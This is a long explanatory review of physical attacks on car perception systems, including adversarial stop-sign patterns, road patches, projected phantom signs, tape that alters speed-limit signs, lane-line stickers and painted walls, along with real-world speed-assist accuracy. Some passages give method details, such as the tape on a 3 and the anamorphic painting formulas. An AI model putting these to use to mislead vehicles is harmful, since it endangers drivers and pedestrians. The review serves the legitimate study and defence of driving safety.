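An error on a car's dashboard display may not affect its braking. In a 2023 paper, Wang and colleagues tested whether detection errors would make a car run a stop sign, though only in simulation. They printed full-size stop signs carrying the most effective published attacks on four detectors, filmed them with a phone from the position of a passing car, and measured how often each detector recognized the sign at each distance. They then randomly removed a simulated car's stop-sign detections at the same rates. The rest of the car's software was realistic, with a standard tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo and speed control from OpenPilot, an open-source driver assistance system. None of the attacks made the car cross the stop line in ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph.

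The same attacks had frame-level success rates between 5 and 71 percent. The highest rate, for Eykholt and colleagues' attack on the detector YOLOv2, largely reflected the detector's short range. YOLOv2 never detected a clean stop sign beyond 20 metres, and more than half of the measured range lay beyond that distance. In the four closer distance ranges, it missed the altered sign in an average of 35 percent of frames and the clean one in 24 percent. Zhao and colleagues' attack on YOLOv3 failed in a more typical way. A car at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to stop, but between 15 and 20 metres the detector still detected the altered sign in 90 percent of frames, so the tracker never lost it.

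Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to account for braking. Earlier methods gave all sizes of the sign equal weight when computing the pattern. The new version weighted each size s by 1/s², in line with how often a camera records it during an approach. It also excluded distances too short for braking and those at which the detector could not detect even an unaltered sign. Either change alone raised the share of runs in which the car ran the stop sign by 20 to 28 percentage points on average, and the two together raised it by about 70. Against YOLOv5, the redesigned pattern caused a violation in every run at 35 mph and in 80 percent at 30 mph, but in only 10 percent at 25 mph, even after a further adjustment. A slower car can stop in a shorter distance, so the pattern has to keep working closer to the sign, where it is weakest.

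The earlier patterns therefore failed partly because they were aimed at the wrong target. The new patterns were still white-box, however, and on a production car they would also have to transfer to an unfamiliar model. The result also depends on how success is defined. The redesigned YOLOv5 pattern hid the sign in at least 93 percent of frames between 20 and 45 metres, but almost never between 5 and 15 metres. A car that remembers detected signs would display this one in the last 15 metres, and the rooftop test would count the attack as a failure. But at 35 mph the car covers those 15 metres in about one second, so it would detect the sign too late to stop at the line.

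Stop signs may also be harder to hide than people. Wang and colleagues pasted Xu and colleagues' T-shirt pattern into real video and fed the resulting detection rates into the same simulator. The simulated car hit the pedestrian in 47 percent of runs with the original pattern and in 82 percent with a redesigned one. Against some detectors, the original worked well at middle distances, where a car has to start braking.

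### Patches that stop a car and patches that steer it

In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked three complete driving programs, TCP, NEAT and Rails. They took the programs from a public competition in the CARLA simulator and left the code unchanged. All three use a neural network to drive from camera images. The attackers knew the network's weights but had no access to the rest of the software. They placed computed patches on the simulated road, some meant to stop the car and others to steer it out of its lane.

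The stopping patches worked on all three programs. Neither a patch of random noise nor one computed without allowing for the simulator's lighting had any effect on TCP. The researchers switched off realistic lighting on the patches because simulated daylight bleached the colours, but a printed patch would have to work in real daylight.

The steering patches failed even though they changed the networks' output. TCP and NEAT predict a series of points for the car to drive through. On a straight road, the patch moved TCP's points to the left, but the car kept going straight. Both programs contain a rule that compares the predicted direction with the direction to the next GPS point on the route and uses the GPS direction if the two differ too much. When Wong and colleagues disabled the rule, TCP left its lane. NEAT still took its turn correctly, probably because the controller that converts points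 into steering commands smoothed out the error. The GPS rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30 percent of locations in the simulated town.

Software can use the planned route to reject a wrong turn but not a stop, since a car may have to stop anywhere. An unneeded stop is usually less dangerous than leaving the lane, although a sudden one can cause a rear-end collision.

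A patch on the road affects a car for a few seconds and cannot respond to what the car does. *Beyond Crash*, by Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), describes an attack called JackZebra that removes both limits. The attacker drives about 12 metres ahead of the victim, with a screen on the rear of the attacker's car. The screen shows one of five computed pictures, each meant to produce a particular steering angle between 18 degrees left and 18 degrees right. A rear-facing camera tracks the victim, and software changes the picture whenever the victim strays from the attacker's route. The screen switches off at red lights so the victim stops normally.

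In CARLA, the attack diverted the victim to the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes with TCP and on the same number with SimLingo, the driving program from the camellia T-shirt tests. It succeeded in 25 of 26 runs on routes with one intersection and 20 of 26 on routes with three. The success against TCP seems to conflict with Wong and colleagues' finding that TCP's GPS rule overruled steering patches. However, Sun and colleagues used a version of TCP prepared for a different benchmark, and that version may not apply the same rule. Small corrections repeated over a long drive may also stay within the deviation such a rule allows.

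Some of the effect could come from the lead car rather than the pictures on its screen. The simulation results do not include a lead car with a blank screen, and a driving model may tend to follow whatever is in front of it. The pictures did have some influence, because the victim's steering changed in the intended direction after 73 percent of picture changes with SimLingo and 78 percent with TCP, compared with about half expected by chance. The attack fell short in three of the 14 combinations of weather and light tested on one route. Heavy rain blurred the screen in two, and a reflection of the low sun changed its colours in the third.

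The physical test used toy cars indoors. Images on a phone on the back of one car turned the other car's wheels by an average of 20.5 degrees to the left and 13.1 degrees to the right, although its steering otherwise stayed near zero. This confirms that a real camera can pick up the images from a real screen, but the test had no intersection, route to keep to or traffic. The attack also worked on two other versions of TCP, but they shared the main part of the network, so this is weak evidence about a manufacturer's own model.

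### Whether end-to-end models lose the protection

An end-to-end network may have no tracker, separate planner or map to stop an error before it moves the car. Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Off the Rails* that several recent research planners are vulnerable for this reason. Each of the four they tested starts with a fixed list of up to 16,384 possible paths. A network scores every path using the camera images, and the planner takes the one with the highest score, without a separate check for collisions. An attacker therefore only has to raise the score of a dangerous path slightly above the safe one's.

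Their attack, DERAIL, computes image changes that favour paths with fast forward motion, sideways drift or abrupt braking. Faint changes to every pixel of the front camera's image led to collisions in 26 to 51 percent of scenes, but making them requires access to the camera feed. More relevant to altered scenes are the tests in which the researchers pasted a patch over part of another vehicle in each image. The collision rate rose from 1.3 to 13.6 percent with the planner DiffusionDrive, from 2.6 to 9.1 percent with GTRS-Aug, and by only one or two percentage points with the other two planners. Patches of random texture had little effect on collisions.

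Even these lower figures probably overstate the danger. Bouzidi and colleagues did not print the patches, and they computed each one on the same recorded drive on which they tested it. The benchmark, NAVSIM, scores one planned path for each recorded scene and does not show the planner new images as the car moves along that path. On a road, the planner would choose again a fraction of a second later, and the attack would have to keep working. The paper's "attack success rate" is even less informative because it counts any fall in the driving score. By that standard, random patches succeeded in 42 to 55 percent of drives.

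In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) tested toy cars in which a neural network picks a point in the camera image and a controller steers towards it. When a projector cast false lane lines on the track, the cars' steering deviated strongly. The cars travelled at one to two metres a second and had no map, second sensor or route against which to check the lines.

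In these studies, protection depends more on the checks around the network than on whether the network is end-to-end. TCP and NEAT are end-to-end models too, and a short GPS-based rule canceled the effect of the steering patches. A manufacturer can put a similar check after any network that outputs a path, as Waymo does with its validation layer. Such a check works only if it has independent information about what the car should do, so a GPS rule that catches a wrong turn would not catch a stop sign that the cameras missed.

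Attacks on end-to-end models can also transfer poorly from one model to another. Changes computed on DiffusionDrive had almost no effect on the GTRS planners, and vice versa, because the two families use different networks and image sizes. Transfer was only partial even within the GTRS family. An attacker who does not know which model a production car uses would face the same obstacle as with the older detectors.

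It is harder to judge whether a car's software retains a sign that is no longer visible. A network that plans only from the latest images would lose a sign as soon as a pattern hid it, so a hiding attack could succeed late in the approach, even after the car had clearly detected the sign. It would also lose a false sign quickly, so an appearing attack would have to last longer. The parked-car test could settle this for any car that brakes for stop signs by itself. A tester would show the car a sign for a second, hide the sign for a minute, and see whether the car still stops.

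## Lookalike, defaced and unusual signs

Most patterns computed to fool machine perception have failed on production cars, but some cars have slowed or stopped for a restaurant logo, a picture on a billboard or a T-shirt. Sign-reading errors have two main causes. Sometimes the system correctly recognizes what looks like a sign but doesn't detect that it has no authority there. In other cases the sign is genuine, but dirt, graffiti, stickers or an unfamiliar format changes what the software reads.

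### Signs without authority

A detector's output doesn't record whether a sign applies to the car. Drivers must obey a stop sign because an authority put it at a junction, facing the traffic. A picture of the same sign on a billboard has no such authority behind it, but can look almost identical in the camera image.

Tesla launched its traffic light and stop sign feature in April 2020. By 10 May, a YouTube video showed a Tesla reacting to a Burger King sign at the bottom of a hill. The car began to slow on a 40 mph road and then carried on, according to Business Insider's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving tech keeps getting fooled by the moon* (2021). The logo only roughly resembles a stop sign, so the detector also got the appearance wrong. In a similar case, described in Schrader's *Tesla Autopilot Confuses Red Text on a Flag for Stop Light* (2020), a Model 3 displayed traffic lights where two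 service station flags had rounded red and orange letters. The displayed lights flickered between red and yellow as the wind moved the flags.

In a case from April 2021, Andy Weedman's Tesla Model 3 kept braking on a stretch of road without a stop sign. After a few drives, Weedman noticed a billboard with a picture of a stop sign, reminding drivers to stop for school buses, according to Jalopnik's *This Billboard That Confuses Tesla Autopilot Is A Good Reminder*. The detector had correctly recognized a stop sign, but it was only a picture. In a second video, the car slowed from 35 mph to a full stop in the middle of the road, Futurism reported. Because the billboard is stationary, the error can recur every time a car with the same software passes.

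Another Model 3 was travelling at about 80 mph behind a truck carrying three traffic lights. According to Jalopnik's *Tesla Autopilot Glitch Makes For Something That Looks Like A Pretty Fun* (2021), the car's display showed a constant stream of traffic lights flying out of the truck and over the car. The software probably treated traffic lights as stationary, so it placed each new detection at a fixed point on the road, which the car then passed. Futurism's *Watch Tesla Autopilot Get Bamboozled by a Truck Hauling Traffic Lights* (2021) noted that the lights were switched off and that the car never seemed to brake for them.

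Driverless vehicles have made similar errors. Jason Carr, who makes videos in Arizona, put on a T-shirt with a stop sign printed on it and stepped out from behind parked cars, and Waymo's robotaxis stopped. Viewers objected that the cars might have stopped for a pedestrian entering the road. Carr then stood on the sidewalk, and the cars stopped in three of four further tests, CarExpert reported. They drove on when he walked away or hid the shirt, which suggests they were reacting to the shirt. Results at night were less consistent, possibly because the shirt reflects less light than a real sign, according to Carscoops. Four tests are too few to estimate how often the trick works. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024) records no actual harm.

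Carr suggested that the cars had mistaken him for a construction worker holding a stop sign. Waymo did not immediately reply to Carscoops, but the explanation is plausible because drivers must obey some portable signs. Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, pointed out in a talk summarized in *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign* that construction workers wave stop signs and school buses carry them. A car that ignored every handheld sign would drive past those workers. Futurism described a Tesla that had trouble with a worker in orange safety gear carrying a real stop sign.

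Motion can help to separate real signs from irrelevant ones, because a sign that moves with traffic cannot mark a junction. In May 2020, a Tesla driving behind a vehicle with a stop sign on its rear distinguished it from a real stop sign, according to Tesla North's *Video Shows How Tesla Autopilot Handles a Moving Stop Sign* (2020). Motion does not help with a sign on a billboard, which is as still as a real one. A sign's absence from a map would not show that it is irrelevant either, because maps also lack genuine temporary signs.

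Business Insider reported that Tesla fixed the Burger King error in a later software update. The coverage of the billboard, the truck and the T-shirt mentions no fix. An engineer can add one logo to the training data as a counterexample, but teaching a car to ignore every pictured stop sign is riskier, because missing a real sign is usually worse than reacting to a picture of one. Jalopnik pointed out that such a car might also ignore a real stop sign in front of a billboard.

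### Projected and briefly displayed signs

Ben Nassi and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel exploited the same weakness deliberately in *MobilBye* (Nassi, Ben-Netanel et al., 2019). They used a drone carrying a small projector to show false traffic signs to a moving car. The car's Mobileye device, an add-on camera system that warns the driver, accepted a projected sign as real.

In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues extended the method to a Tesla Model X with two generations of Tesla's hardware, 2.5 and 3. ADAS stands for advanced driver-assistance system, and a "phantom" is a flat picture of a sign, person or vehicle. The Tesla braked for a pedestrian projected onto the road. Autopilot also stopped the car in the middle of the road for a stop sign inserted briefly into a video advertisement. The researchers played the advertisement, for McDonald's, on a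 42-inch television that stood in for a digital billboard on a campus road. They had added the stop sign to nine consecutive frames, lasting half a second in all (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, *Demo*, 2021).

The team also reported success with a stop sign shown for only 125 milliseconds. A camera recording 20 images a second would capture the sign in two or three of them, barely enough for a tracker that requires three detections in a row. The result supports Wang and colleagues' argument that it is easier to fool a car by showing it a false sign than by hiding a real one.

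The Model X stopped even though it also had radar and ultrasonic sensors. Nassi and colleagues suspect that it follows a "better safe than sorry" policy, reacting to what the camera detects even if no other sensor confirms it. Depth sensors should help more against a projected pedestrian than against a sign on a screen, because a real person has a body that reflects radar waves, whereas a real sign is flat like the screen.

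In a later paper, *bAdvertisement*, Nassi, Shams and colleagues (2022) tested which features of a sign the Mobileye 630 PRO relies on. They projected signs in their true colours and in colours that no real sign uses, then drove towards them at about 25 km/h. The device accepted all of them, as well as signs projected onto the leaves of a tree. The researchers concluded that it classifies signs by shape, regardless of colour or surroundings.

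They then printed a lottery advertisement showing winning numbers in circles and stuck it to the back of a car to imitate an advertisement on a bus. They had changed one number from 35 to 30, because the device recognizes 30 km/h signs but not 35 km/h ones. The device displayed a 30 km/h limit. It also displayed a 50 km/h limit after reading a 50 that was in the original advertisement, so an ordinary lottery poster on a bus could presumably cause the same error. The paper describes these results as making cars slow down or speed up, but the device only informs the driver, who would have to act on the false limit.

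Nassi and colleagues informed Tesla and Mobileye of the phantom attacks but do not report a fix from either company. They argue that phantoms, unlike ordinary software bugs, can't be patched with one extra condition, because the makers never trained the models to tell real objects from pictures of them. In January 2020, Nassi, Nassi and colleagues (2020) wrote that nobody had yet encountered such attacks in the wild.

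### Tape on a speed limit sign

In the best-known alteration of a genuine sign, researchers at the security company McAfee used a strip of black electrical tape about two inches long to extend the middle stroke of the 3 on a 35 mph sign. Two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X, read the sign as 85. McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes how the team arrived at the tape. They began with four stickers computed to fool their own webcam classifier, and these also fooled the Mobileye camera in the Teslas. They then removed stickers to find the point at which the attack would fail, but the cameras still misread the sign with only the tape left.

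The experiment is therefore weaker evidence for computed patterns than it first appears. The four stickers may have worked on the Mobileye camera only because they changed the shape of the digit, in which case the optimization contributed little. The tape counts as improvised interference, since anyone who notices that a 3 resembles an 8 could think of it.

The misreading could also affect the car's speed, because double-tapping the cruise control lever on these cars set the cruising speed to the limit the car had read. The Tesla began accelerating towards 85 mph before the testers braked. It reached up to 50 mph, according to Futurism's *Cruise Uncontrolled*. For the misreading to cause speeding, a driver would have had to engage cruise control, overlook the 85 on the display and let the car accelerate. McAfee called the work "highly academic".

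The affected cars had Tesla's first hardware package, which was installed between 2014 and 2016 and used Mobileye's EyeQ3 chip. Mobileye cameras were in more than 40 million vehicles at the time, but that figure covers the whole product line and does not show how many cars would misread the tape. Neither company announced a plan to correct the existing hardware. Mobileye told McAfee that newer versions handled such cases. In testing that McAfee described as very limited, a 2020 car with Mobileye's latest camera was not fooled. Tesla had stopped using Mobileye cameras by then, and its newest cars did not appear to read traffic signs at all.

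### Graffiti and stickers

*Analysis of Market-Ready Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Cars* (2021) reports a University of Zagreb test of 17 cars from 14 brands, most of them built in 2020. The researchers put up seven new signs on a campus road, four with speed limits and three prohibiting overtaking. Each car drove past them once in each of nine conditions, which gave 119 possible readings per condition.

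| Condition of the signs | Read correctly | Not recognized | Misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 73% | 22% | 5% |
| Red ring covered in black | 59% | 36% | 5% |
| Small changes to the symbol, first set | 20% | 53% | 27% |
| Small changes to the symbol, second set | 4% | 82% | 14% |
| Last digit covered, or pictured cars covered or mirrored | 34% | 63% | 3% |
| Half covered (three layouts), or graffiti over the symbol | 0–2% | 98–100% | 0–2% |

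No car read any of the signs with graffiti correctly, and most of the time the cars displayed no reading at all. Small changes were more deceptive because they produced many more wrong readings. A driver whose display stays blank can still look at the sign, but a wrong number may mislead a driver who missed the sign. The black ring had a much smaller effect than the changes to the symbol. This fits the finding that Mobileye's device ignored colour, though the drop from 73 to 59 percent suggests that some of the cars use colour.

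The figures need careful interpretation, partly because the unaltered signs that cars failed to recognize were mainly overtaking prohibitions, which some of the cars are not designed to display. One small change made a 60 look close to an 80, so people might misread it too. The researchers added the graffiti themselves and covered the symbol with it. However, they tested new signs in sunny weather with no other traffic, so the clean signs were as easy to read as they would ever be.

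Ordinary stickers do less harm when placed at random. Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues, in *Traffic Sign Classifiers Under Physical World Realistic Sticker Occlusions* (2022), trained 11 image classifiers on German signs and digitally added realistic stickers to the test images. Up to five randomly placed stickers, covering as much as 20 percent of the sign, caused no significant drop in accuracy. The team then tried each sticker in 100 random positions, kept the combination of sticker and position that hurt the classifier most, and repeated the process for the next sticker. Two or three stickers chosen this way brought accuracy on the "children crossing" sign close to zero.

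Of the five types tested, the 30 km/h sign was the most sensitive and the stop sign the most robust. A stop sign has four letters and a shape that no other sign in the collection shares, but only the 3 distinguishes a 30 sign from a 20 or an 80, so one sticker can hide the difference. This also explains why McAfee's tape was so effective, and why the Zagreb graffiti, which covered the symbols, did much more damage than random stickers. The comparison is imperfect because a production system, unlike a classifier, can reject a doubtful sign and display nothing.

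Street art that wasn't made to fool a recognition system will therefore often fail to do so, unlike the graffiti-shaped stickers that Eykholt and colleagues computed. Vandalism also seems to be a fairly rare kind of damage on major roads. *Rethinking Infrastructure Inspection as Image Difference Classification* (2026) presents 970 pairs of sign photographs from National Highways, which runs England's motorways and main trunk roads. Annotators labelled 184 of the signs as having a detached or insecure face and 20 as vandalized, making vandalism the smallest of the nine categories. The collection is not a random sample, and city streets probably have more graffiti than motorways. Researchers at SeoulTech in South Korea suggest that natural wear could also fool recognition systems, according to IMV Europe's *Worn traffic signs pose risks for vision-based driving systems*.

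### Signs outside the expected format

Some clean, genuine signs cause errors because they do not match what the software was built to read. Mobileye's device had no category for 35 km/h, so it could not have displayed that limit however clear the sign was. Other systems accept too wide a range of designs. *Effects of Real-Life Traffic Sign Alteration on YOLOv7* (2023) shows the detector YOLOv7 labelling a green sign as a stop sign, although colour, shape and wording all affected its confidence. A Jalopnik writer fooled a Mazda's sign reader with markers and a misspelled sign. Wording can also mislead some vision-language models, which follow instructions written on a sign.

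Manufacturers list many of these cases as known limits. Kia's *Limitations of Intelligent Speed Limit Assist*, a page of its owner's manual, warns that the function may fail if a sign is dirty or partly hidden, or if its text or picture differs from the standard. The page also lists signs attached to another vehicle, illuminated signs, signs on a nearby road and signs between a main road and its exit. The function may also mistake numbers or pictures on other signs for a speed limit, as happened with the lottery advertisement.

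The list covers both mechanisms, since it includes readable signs that do not apply to the car, such as those on another vehicle or a nearby road, and dirty signs that apply but are hard to read. Kia leaves the driver responsible for following the limit, which is reasonable for a supplemental function. But the list is too long for a driver to check against every sign, and it does not include how often each problem occurs.

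### How often cars show the wrong limit

Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) uses cameras and maps to identify speed limits and warns the driver. The EU has required it in new cars since July 2024. In June 2026, the British vehicle-testing organization Thatcham Research published results for three cars that its staff had driven for just over 4,500 miles on many kinds of road. *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) gives the best and worst scores, and Auto Express's *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* names the cars.

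| Car | Correct over distance driven | Correct at limit changes |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% |

The distance measure is the share of the distance driven with the correct speed limit on display. The event measure is the share of limit changes handled correctly. Suppose a car drives 100 km and the limit changes 20 times. If the car gets five changes wrong but each error lasts only 1 km, it shows the correct limit for 95 percent of the distance but handles only 75 percent of the changes correctly. A long motorway with one limit adds a lot of correct distance but hardly any limit changes.

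Comparing the two scores also gives a rough idea of how long errors last. If every wrong display begins at a limit change, dividing the share of distance that is wrong by the share of changes that are wrong gives the length of a typical error as a fraction of the average distance between changes. The MG was wrong over 8.7 percent of the distance and at 25.7 percent of the changes, so its typical error lasted about a third of that average distance. The fraction was about a sixth for the BMW and roughly an eighth for the Tesla. The Tesla's errors may have been brief, or they may have occurred mostly where limits change often, as in towns. Either would explain why the Tesla nearly matched the BMW over distance while making almost twice as many errors at limit changes.

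The event measure is more informative about altered signs, because a defaced sign usually causes errors where the limit changes. It is also closer to what a driver notices. Thatcham ignored delays of up to two seconds, so slow but correct updates do not explain the low scores.

For EU approval, a car must show the correct limit over at least 90 percent of a test distance of about 250 miles, and must show a new limit within two seconds of passing the sign. All three cars would meet the distance requirement on Thatcham's figures. Yousif Al-Ani, Thatcham's principal engineer for driver assistance, told Auto Express that cars should probably have to get at least 90 percent of limit changes right. The BMW would narrowly pass that test, and the other two would fail.

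Euro NCAP, which gives new cars safety ratings, now uses both measures. Its *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2025), in use since January 2026, awards two points for exceeding 80 percent over distance and two for the event measure. The protocol lists the event threshold as "80 -10%", which apparently means 80 percent with a tolerance of ten points. Only the Tesla and the BMW would earn the event points without the tolerance, but the MG, at 74.3 percent, would earn them with it. The comparison is approximate because Euro NCAP's route covers at least 2,000 km in three to five countries, and its event measure counts only the kinds of speed limit that the manufacturer claims the car can handle.

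The new thresholds are lenient, but the event score adds information that earlier ratings lacked. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* noted that Euro NCAP had previously called the speed assistance "adequate" in both the MG ZS and the BMW 5 Series, which includes the i5. Thatcham's event scores for the two cars differ by 16 points. In the United States, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's draft *Intelligent speed assistance protocol* (2026) also includes requirements for displaying the limit.

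All three cars sometimes displayed limits that do not legally exist in the UK, including 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph. Some of the low numbers may have been accurate readings of other signs without authority, since 5 and 10 mph signs are common on private land. Al-Ani recommends filtering out impossible values, which would remove a 100 but not a 30 misread as a 50. A false limit matters more if adaptive cruise control uses it, because the car may then brake or accelerate sharply. Thatcham is also concerned that drivers who see too many errors will switch the function off.

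Altered signs cause only some of these errors. Al-Ani attributed the Tesla's problems to poor map data in the countryside and to LED speed limit signs. Thatcham's results therefore give only the maximum share of limit changes on these roads where altered signs could have caused errors, which is 9.7 percent for the BMW and 25.7 percent for the MG. The true figures are probably far lower. If 2 percent of signs were vandalized, about the share in the National Highways collection, and the MG failed at every one of them, vandalism would account for about two of its 25.7 percentage points.

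## Painted roads, murals and painted walls

A misread speed limit often appears only on a display, where the driver can ignore it. Road markings affect the car more directly, because lane-centering systems steer by them. Paint can also mislead obstacle detection, since a picture on a road or wall may resemble a solid object or an open road.

### How software finds a lane

White paint reflects more light than asphalt, so brightness changes sharply at the edge of a line. 3M's *Machine Vision and Contrast* explains that simple software finds edges by calculating how quickly pixel values change in one direction, and corners by doing the same in two directions. Neural networks learn what lane lines look like from examples, but they also need contrast between the line and the road.

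An edge may belong to a shadow, a kerb or a crack, so the software uses geometry to decide which edges form a lane. In *WIP: On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2022), Sato and Chen sort lane detectors into four kinds. Segmentation models label every pixel as line or background, and other code joins the line pixels into curves. Row-wise models assume that a lane line runs away from the car and crosses each row of the image only once. Anchor-based models start with straight lines and shift points on them sideways. Curve-fitting models output the parameters of a curve directly. A straight white line added to the road fits all of these assumptions.

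The steering software typically aims midway between the left and right lane lines, so a false or bent line moves the target. One bad image has almost no effect, because cars limit how fast the steering can change. In the open-source system OpenPilot, the steering angle can change by at most 1.25 degrees from one image to the next. Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Dirty Road Can Attack* that, at 45 mph, this moves the car sideways by no more than 0.3 millimetres. An attack on lane centering therefore has to work in many images in a row.

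Flat paint can look like an obstacle because a camera records the direction light comes from but not how far it has travelled. From one position, a drawing on the ground and a solid box can produce the same image. Without lidar, software must estimate depth from learned cues, such as size and perspective, or from how the view changes as the car moves.

### Stickers and patches on the road

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes two attacks on the lane detection of a Tesla Model S with hardware 2.5 and software from 2018. The lab first tried to hide a lane line. Faint computed noise barely changed what the car detected, and a driver would probably notice even the smallest patches that removed a line on a real road. The lab suspected that Tesla had trained the network on many broken and partly covered lines.

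Creating a false line was easier. When the lab added three small squares to a camera image, the software detected a lane with high confidence. The lab then stuck small markers on the ground at an intersection, in a row leading towards the oncoming lane. With Autosteer on, the car treated them as a continuation of its right-hand line and headed into the oncoming lane. A later academic study, *Too Good to Be Safe*, also reports that unobtrusive markings misled a Model S with Autosteer on. A network that has learned to complete broken lines may well be more likely to detect a line in a few stickers.

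Sato and Chen object that lane centering is generally not designed for intersections without lane lines. This is a fair limitation, although Autosteer did keep running there. The software's age is a bigger limitation. Tesla has since moved to end-to-end training, so the sticker result is weak evidence about its current cars.

Sato and colleagues attacked roads with lane lines. They computed a grey pattern that resembles dirt on a road repair, kept it darker than the lane lines, and left the lines visible. A car centred in a 3.6-metre-wide highway lane reaches the line after moving 0.735 metres sideways; they put the distance at 0.285 metres on a local road. They counted an attack as successful if the car moved that far within 2.5 seconds, a common figure for a driver's average reaction time to a hazard.

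The computation has to allow for the car's movement. Once the patch has turned the car slightly left, the camera sees a different part of the road, and a pattern computed for the original path may stop working. Sato and colleagues used a model of the car's motion to redraw each later image as the camera would see it after the attack had moved the car. With a 12-metre patch, this method succeeded in 66 percent of scenarios, while a pattern computed without the motion model never succeeded and plain white lines drawn in the same area succeeded in 2.5 percent. With a 36-metre patch, the rates were 100 percent with the motion model, 50 percent without it and 54 percent for the white lines.

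The full method succeeded in at least 97.5 percent of 80 scenarios based on recordings of real drives. It took about 0.9 seconds on average, so even a driver who reacted in 1.5 seconds would be too late. In a survey of 100 people, fewer than a quarter said they would take over before the most visible version of the patch took effect.

Sato and colleagues tested the physical steps separately. They printed the road and the patch on paper at one-twelfth scale and pointed OpenPilot's camera at them. The software output a left steering angle of 24.5 degrees, close to the 23.4 degrees they had designed for, and the effect persisted under 12 lighting conditions. For the driving test, they fed false lane-detection results into OpenPilot on a 2019 Toyota Camry travelling at about 28 mph. The car hit cardboard boxes beside the lane in all ten runs. Its automatic emergency braking never activated, and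 neither did the lane departure warning, because it used the same false lines. No real car drove over a full-size printed patch. The patch in the collision simulations was 70 metres long, and attackers posing as road workers would need considerable work to install it.

They tested only one product, OpenPilot, in versions now more than six years old. Patches computed on one of three versions of its lane detector worked on the other two 63 percent of the time on average. Sato and Chen later compared the four kinds of lane detector by connecting one academic model of each kind to OpenPilot's steering software. They used 20 highway recordings, with separate attacks on each to steer the car left and right.

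| Kind of lane detector | Strayed with no attack | Drawn white line succeeded | Computed patch succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve-fitting | 5% | 30% | 48% |
| Segmentation | 30% | 58% | 78% |
| Row-wise | 25% | 83% | 75% |
| Anchor-based | 20% | 90% | 78% |

An attack succeeded if it moved the simulated car more than 0.735 metres in the intended direction within 2.5 seconds. The first column gives the share of drives in which the software strayed that far from the human driver's path without any attack. Three of the models did so in at least a fifth of drives, so they were much less reliable than a product should be.

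An ordinary white line misled two of the models more than the computed patch did, which suggests that a careless road crew could cause similar errors. Sato and Chen note that Tesla's Model S used segmentation and OpenPilot used curve fitting, the two kinds of model that best resisted drawn lines, and think the companies chose them carefully. OpenPilot may also have chosen curve fitting because it needs little enough computation to run on a device like a smartphone.

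### Drawings that look solid

Anamorphic art is a distorted picture that looks right from one position. Street artists use it to draw holes and objects that seem three-dimensional. Suppose a camera at height H is a distance d from the near edge of a drawing, and the drawn object should appear to have height h and width w. The drawing must then have this length on the ground, and this width at its far edge:

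length = d·h/(H − h)

far width = w·H/(H − h)

To look like an object 1 metre high and 1.8 metres wide to a camera 1.5 metres up and 8 metres away, a road painting must be 16 metres long and 5.4 metres wide at its far end. Both dimensions grow without limit as the object's height approaches the camera's. Any part of the object above camera height would appear above the horizon, where there is no road to paint. A convincing painting of a full-size car or standing adult is therefore impossible on flat ground, though one of a low obstacle is feasible.

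Shuvo and Hossain (2025), in *PHANTOM*, used this geometry to put pictures of cars on the road in the CARLA simulator. They searched for the distance, width and height that best fooled YOLOv2, then tested the drawing on four other detectors, none newer than 2020. Faster R-CNN detected a false vehicle in every image from 9 metres, YOLOv5 and SSD from 7 metres, and RetinaNet only at 6 metres. Rain weakened the effect, but the drawing still worked at 7 metres.

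These results are for individual frames, and the short range limits the damage. A car at 40 mph covers 8 metres in under half a second, so it would drive over the paint before it could stop. The main risk is that it brakes hard and is hit from behind. Shuvo and Hossain also simulated connected cars that broadcast false emergency messages after such an error, which raised the peak age of other cars' safety information by 68 to 89 percent. They did not paint a real road or test a production car. The Tesla that braked for a pedestrian projected onto the road is better evidence that a flat picture can affect a production car.

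The Advocate's *Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy implies rainbow crosswalks could lead to traffic dangers* mentions that some cities paint crosswalks to look three-dimensional so that drivers will slow down. A camera might also mistake the seemingly raised bars for objects, but simulated cars on asphalt are too different a case to predict how often this would happen.

### A wall painted as open road

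In March 2025, the YouTuber and former NASA engineer Mark Rober built a styrofoam wall across a road and covered it with a picture of the road continuing. A Tesla Model Y on Autopilot drove through it at 40 mph, while a car with lidar stopped, according to ZME Science's *A cartoonish crash test raises real questions about Tesla’s Autopilot*. Tangermann reported in Futurism that the second car was a Lexus SUV with equipment from the lidar company Luminar. The Tesla also failed tests with simulated rain and fog. Because the two vehicles differed in software as well as sensors, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of lidar, though lidar should detect such a wall.

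Tesla's supporters disputed the test. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v13 passes the ‘painted wall test’ while FSD v12 fails* (2025) complained that Rober had not shown the car's software version or model year. The pro-Tesla site also argued that any Tesla would fail if the driver accelerated to 40 mph and engaged Autopilot at the last moment. The braking arithmetic supports the second point. At 40 mph, a car needs about 27 metres to stop even when braking at 6 m/s², and without braking it covers that distance in 1.5 seconds. If the driver engaged Autopilot less than 1.5 seconds before reaching the wall, the result would not be evidence about the camera. Rober released raw footage after the criticism, but the questions continued.

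Another objection was that Rober tested Autopilot, an older driver assistance system, instead of Tesla's more capable Full Self-Driving. The writer Brad Templeton argued on his site, Brad Ideas, that nobody should expect Autopilot to handle such a wall and that Rober should have tested the current state of the art. A reader replied that many older Teslas are still on the road. Both points are reasonable. Testing Autopilot was relevant to the cars people were driving, but it could not show the limits of camera-only driving.

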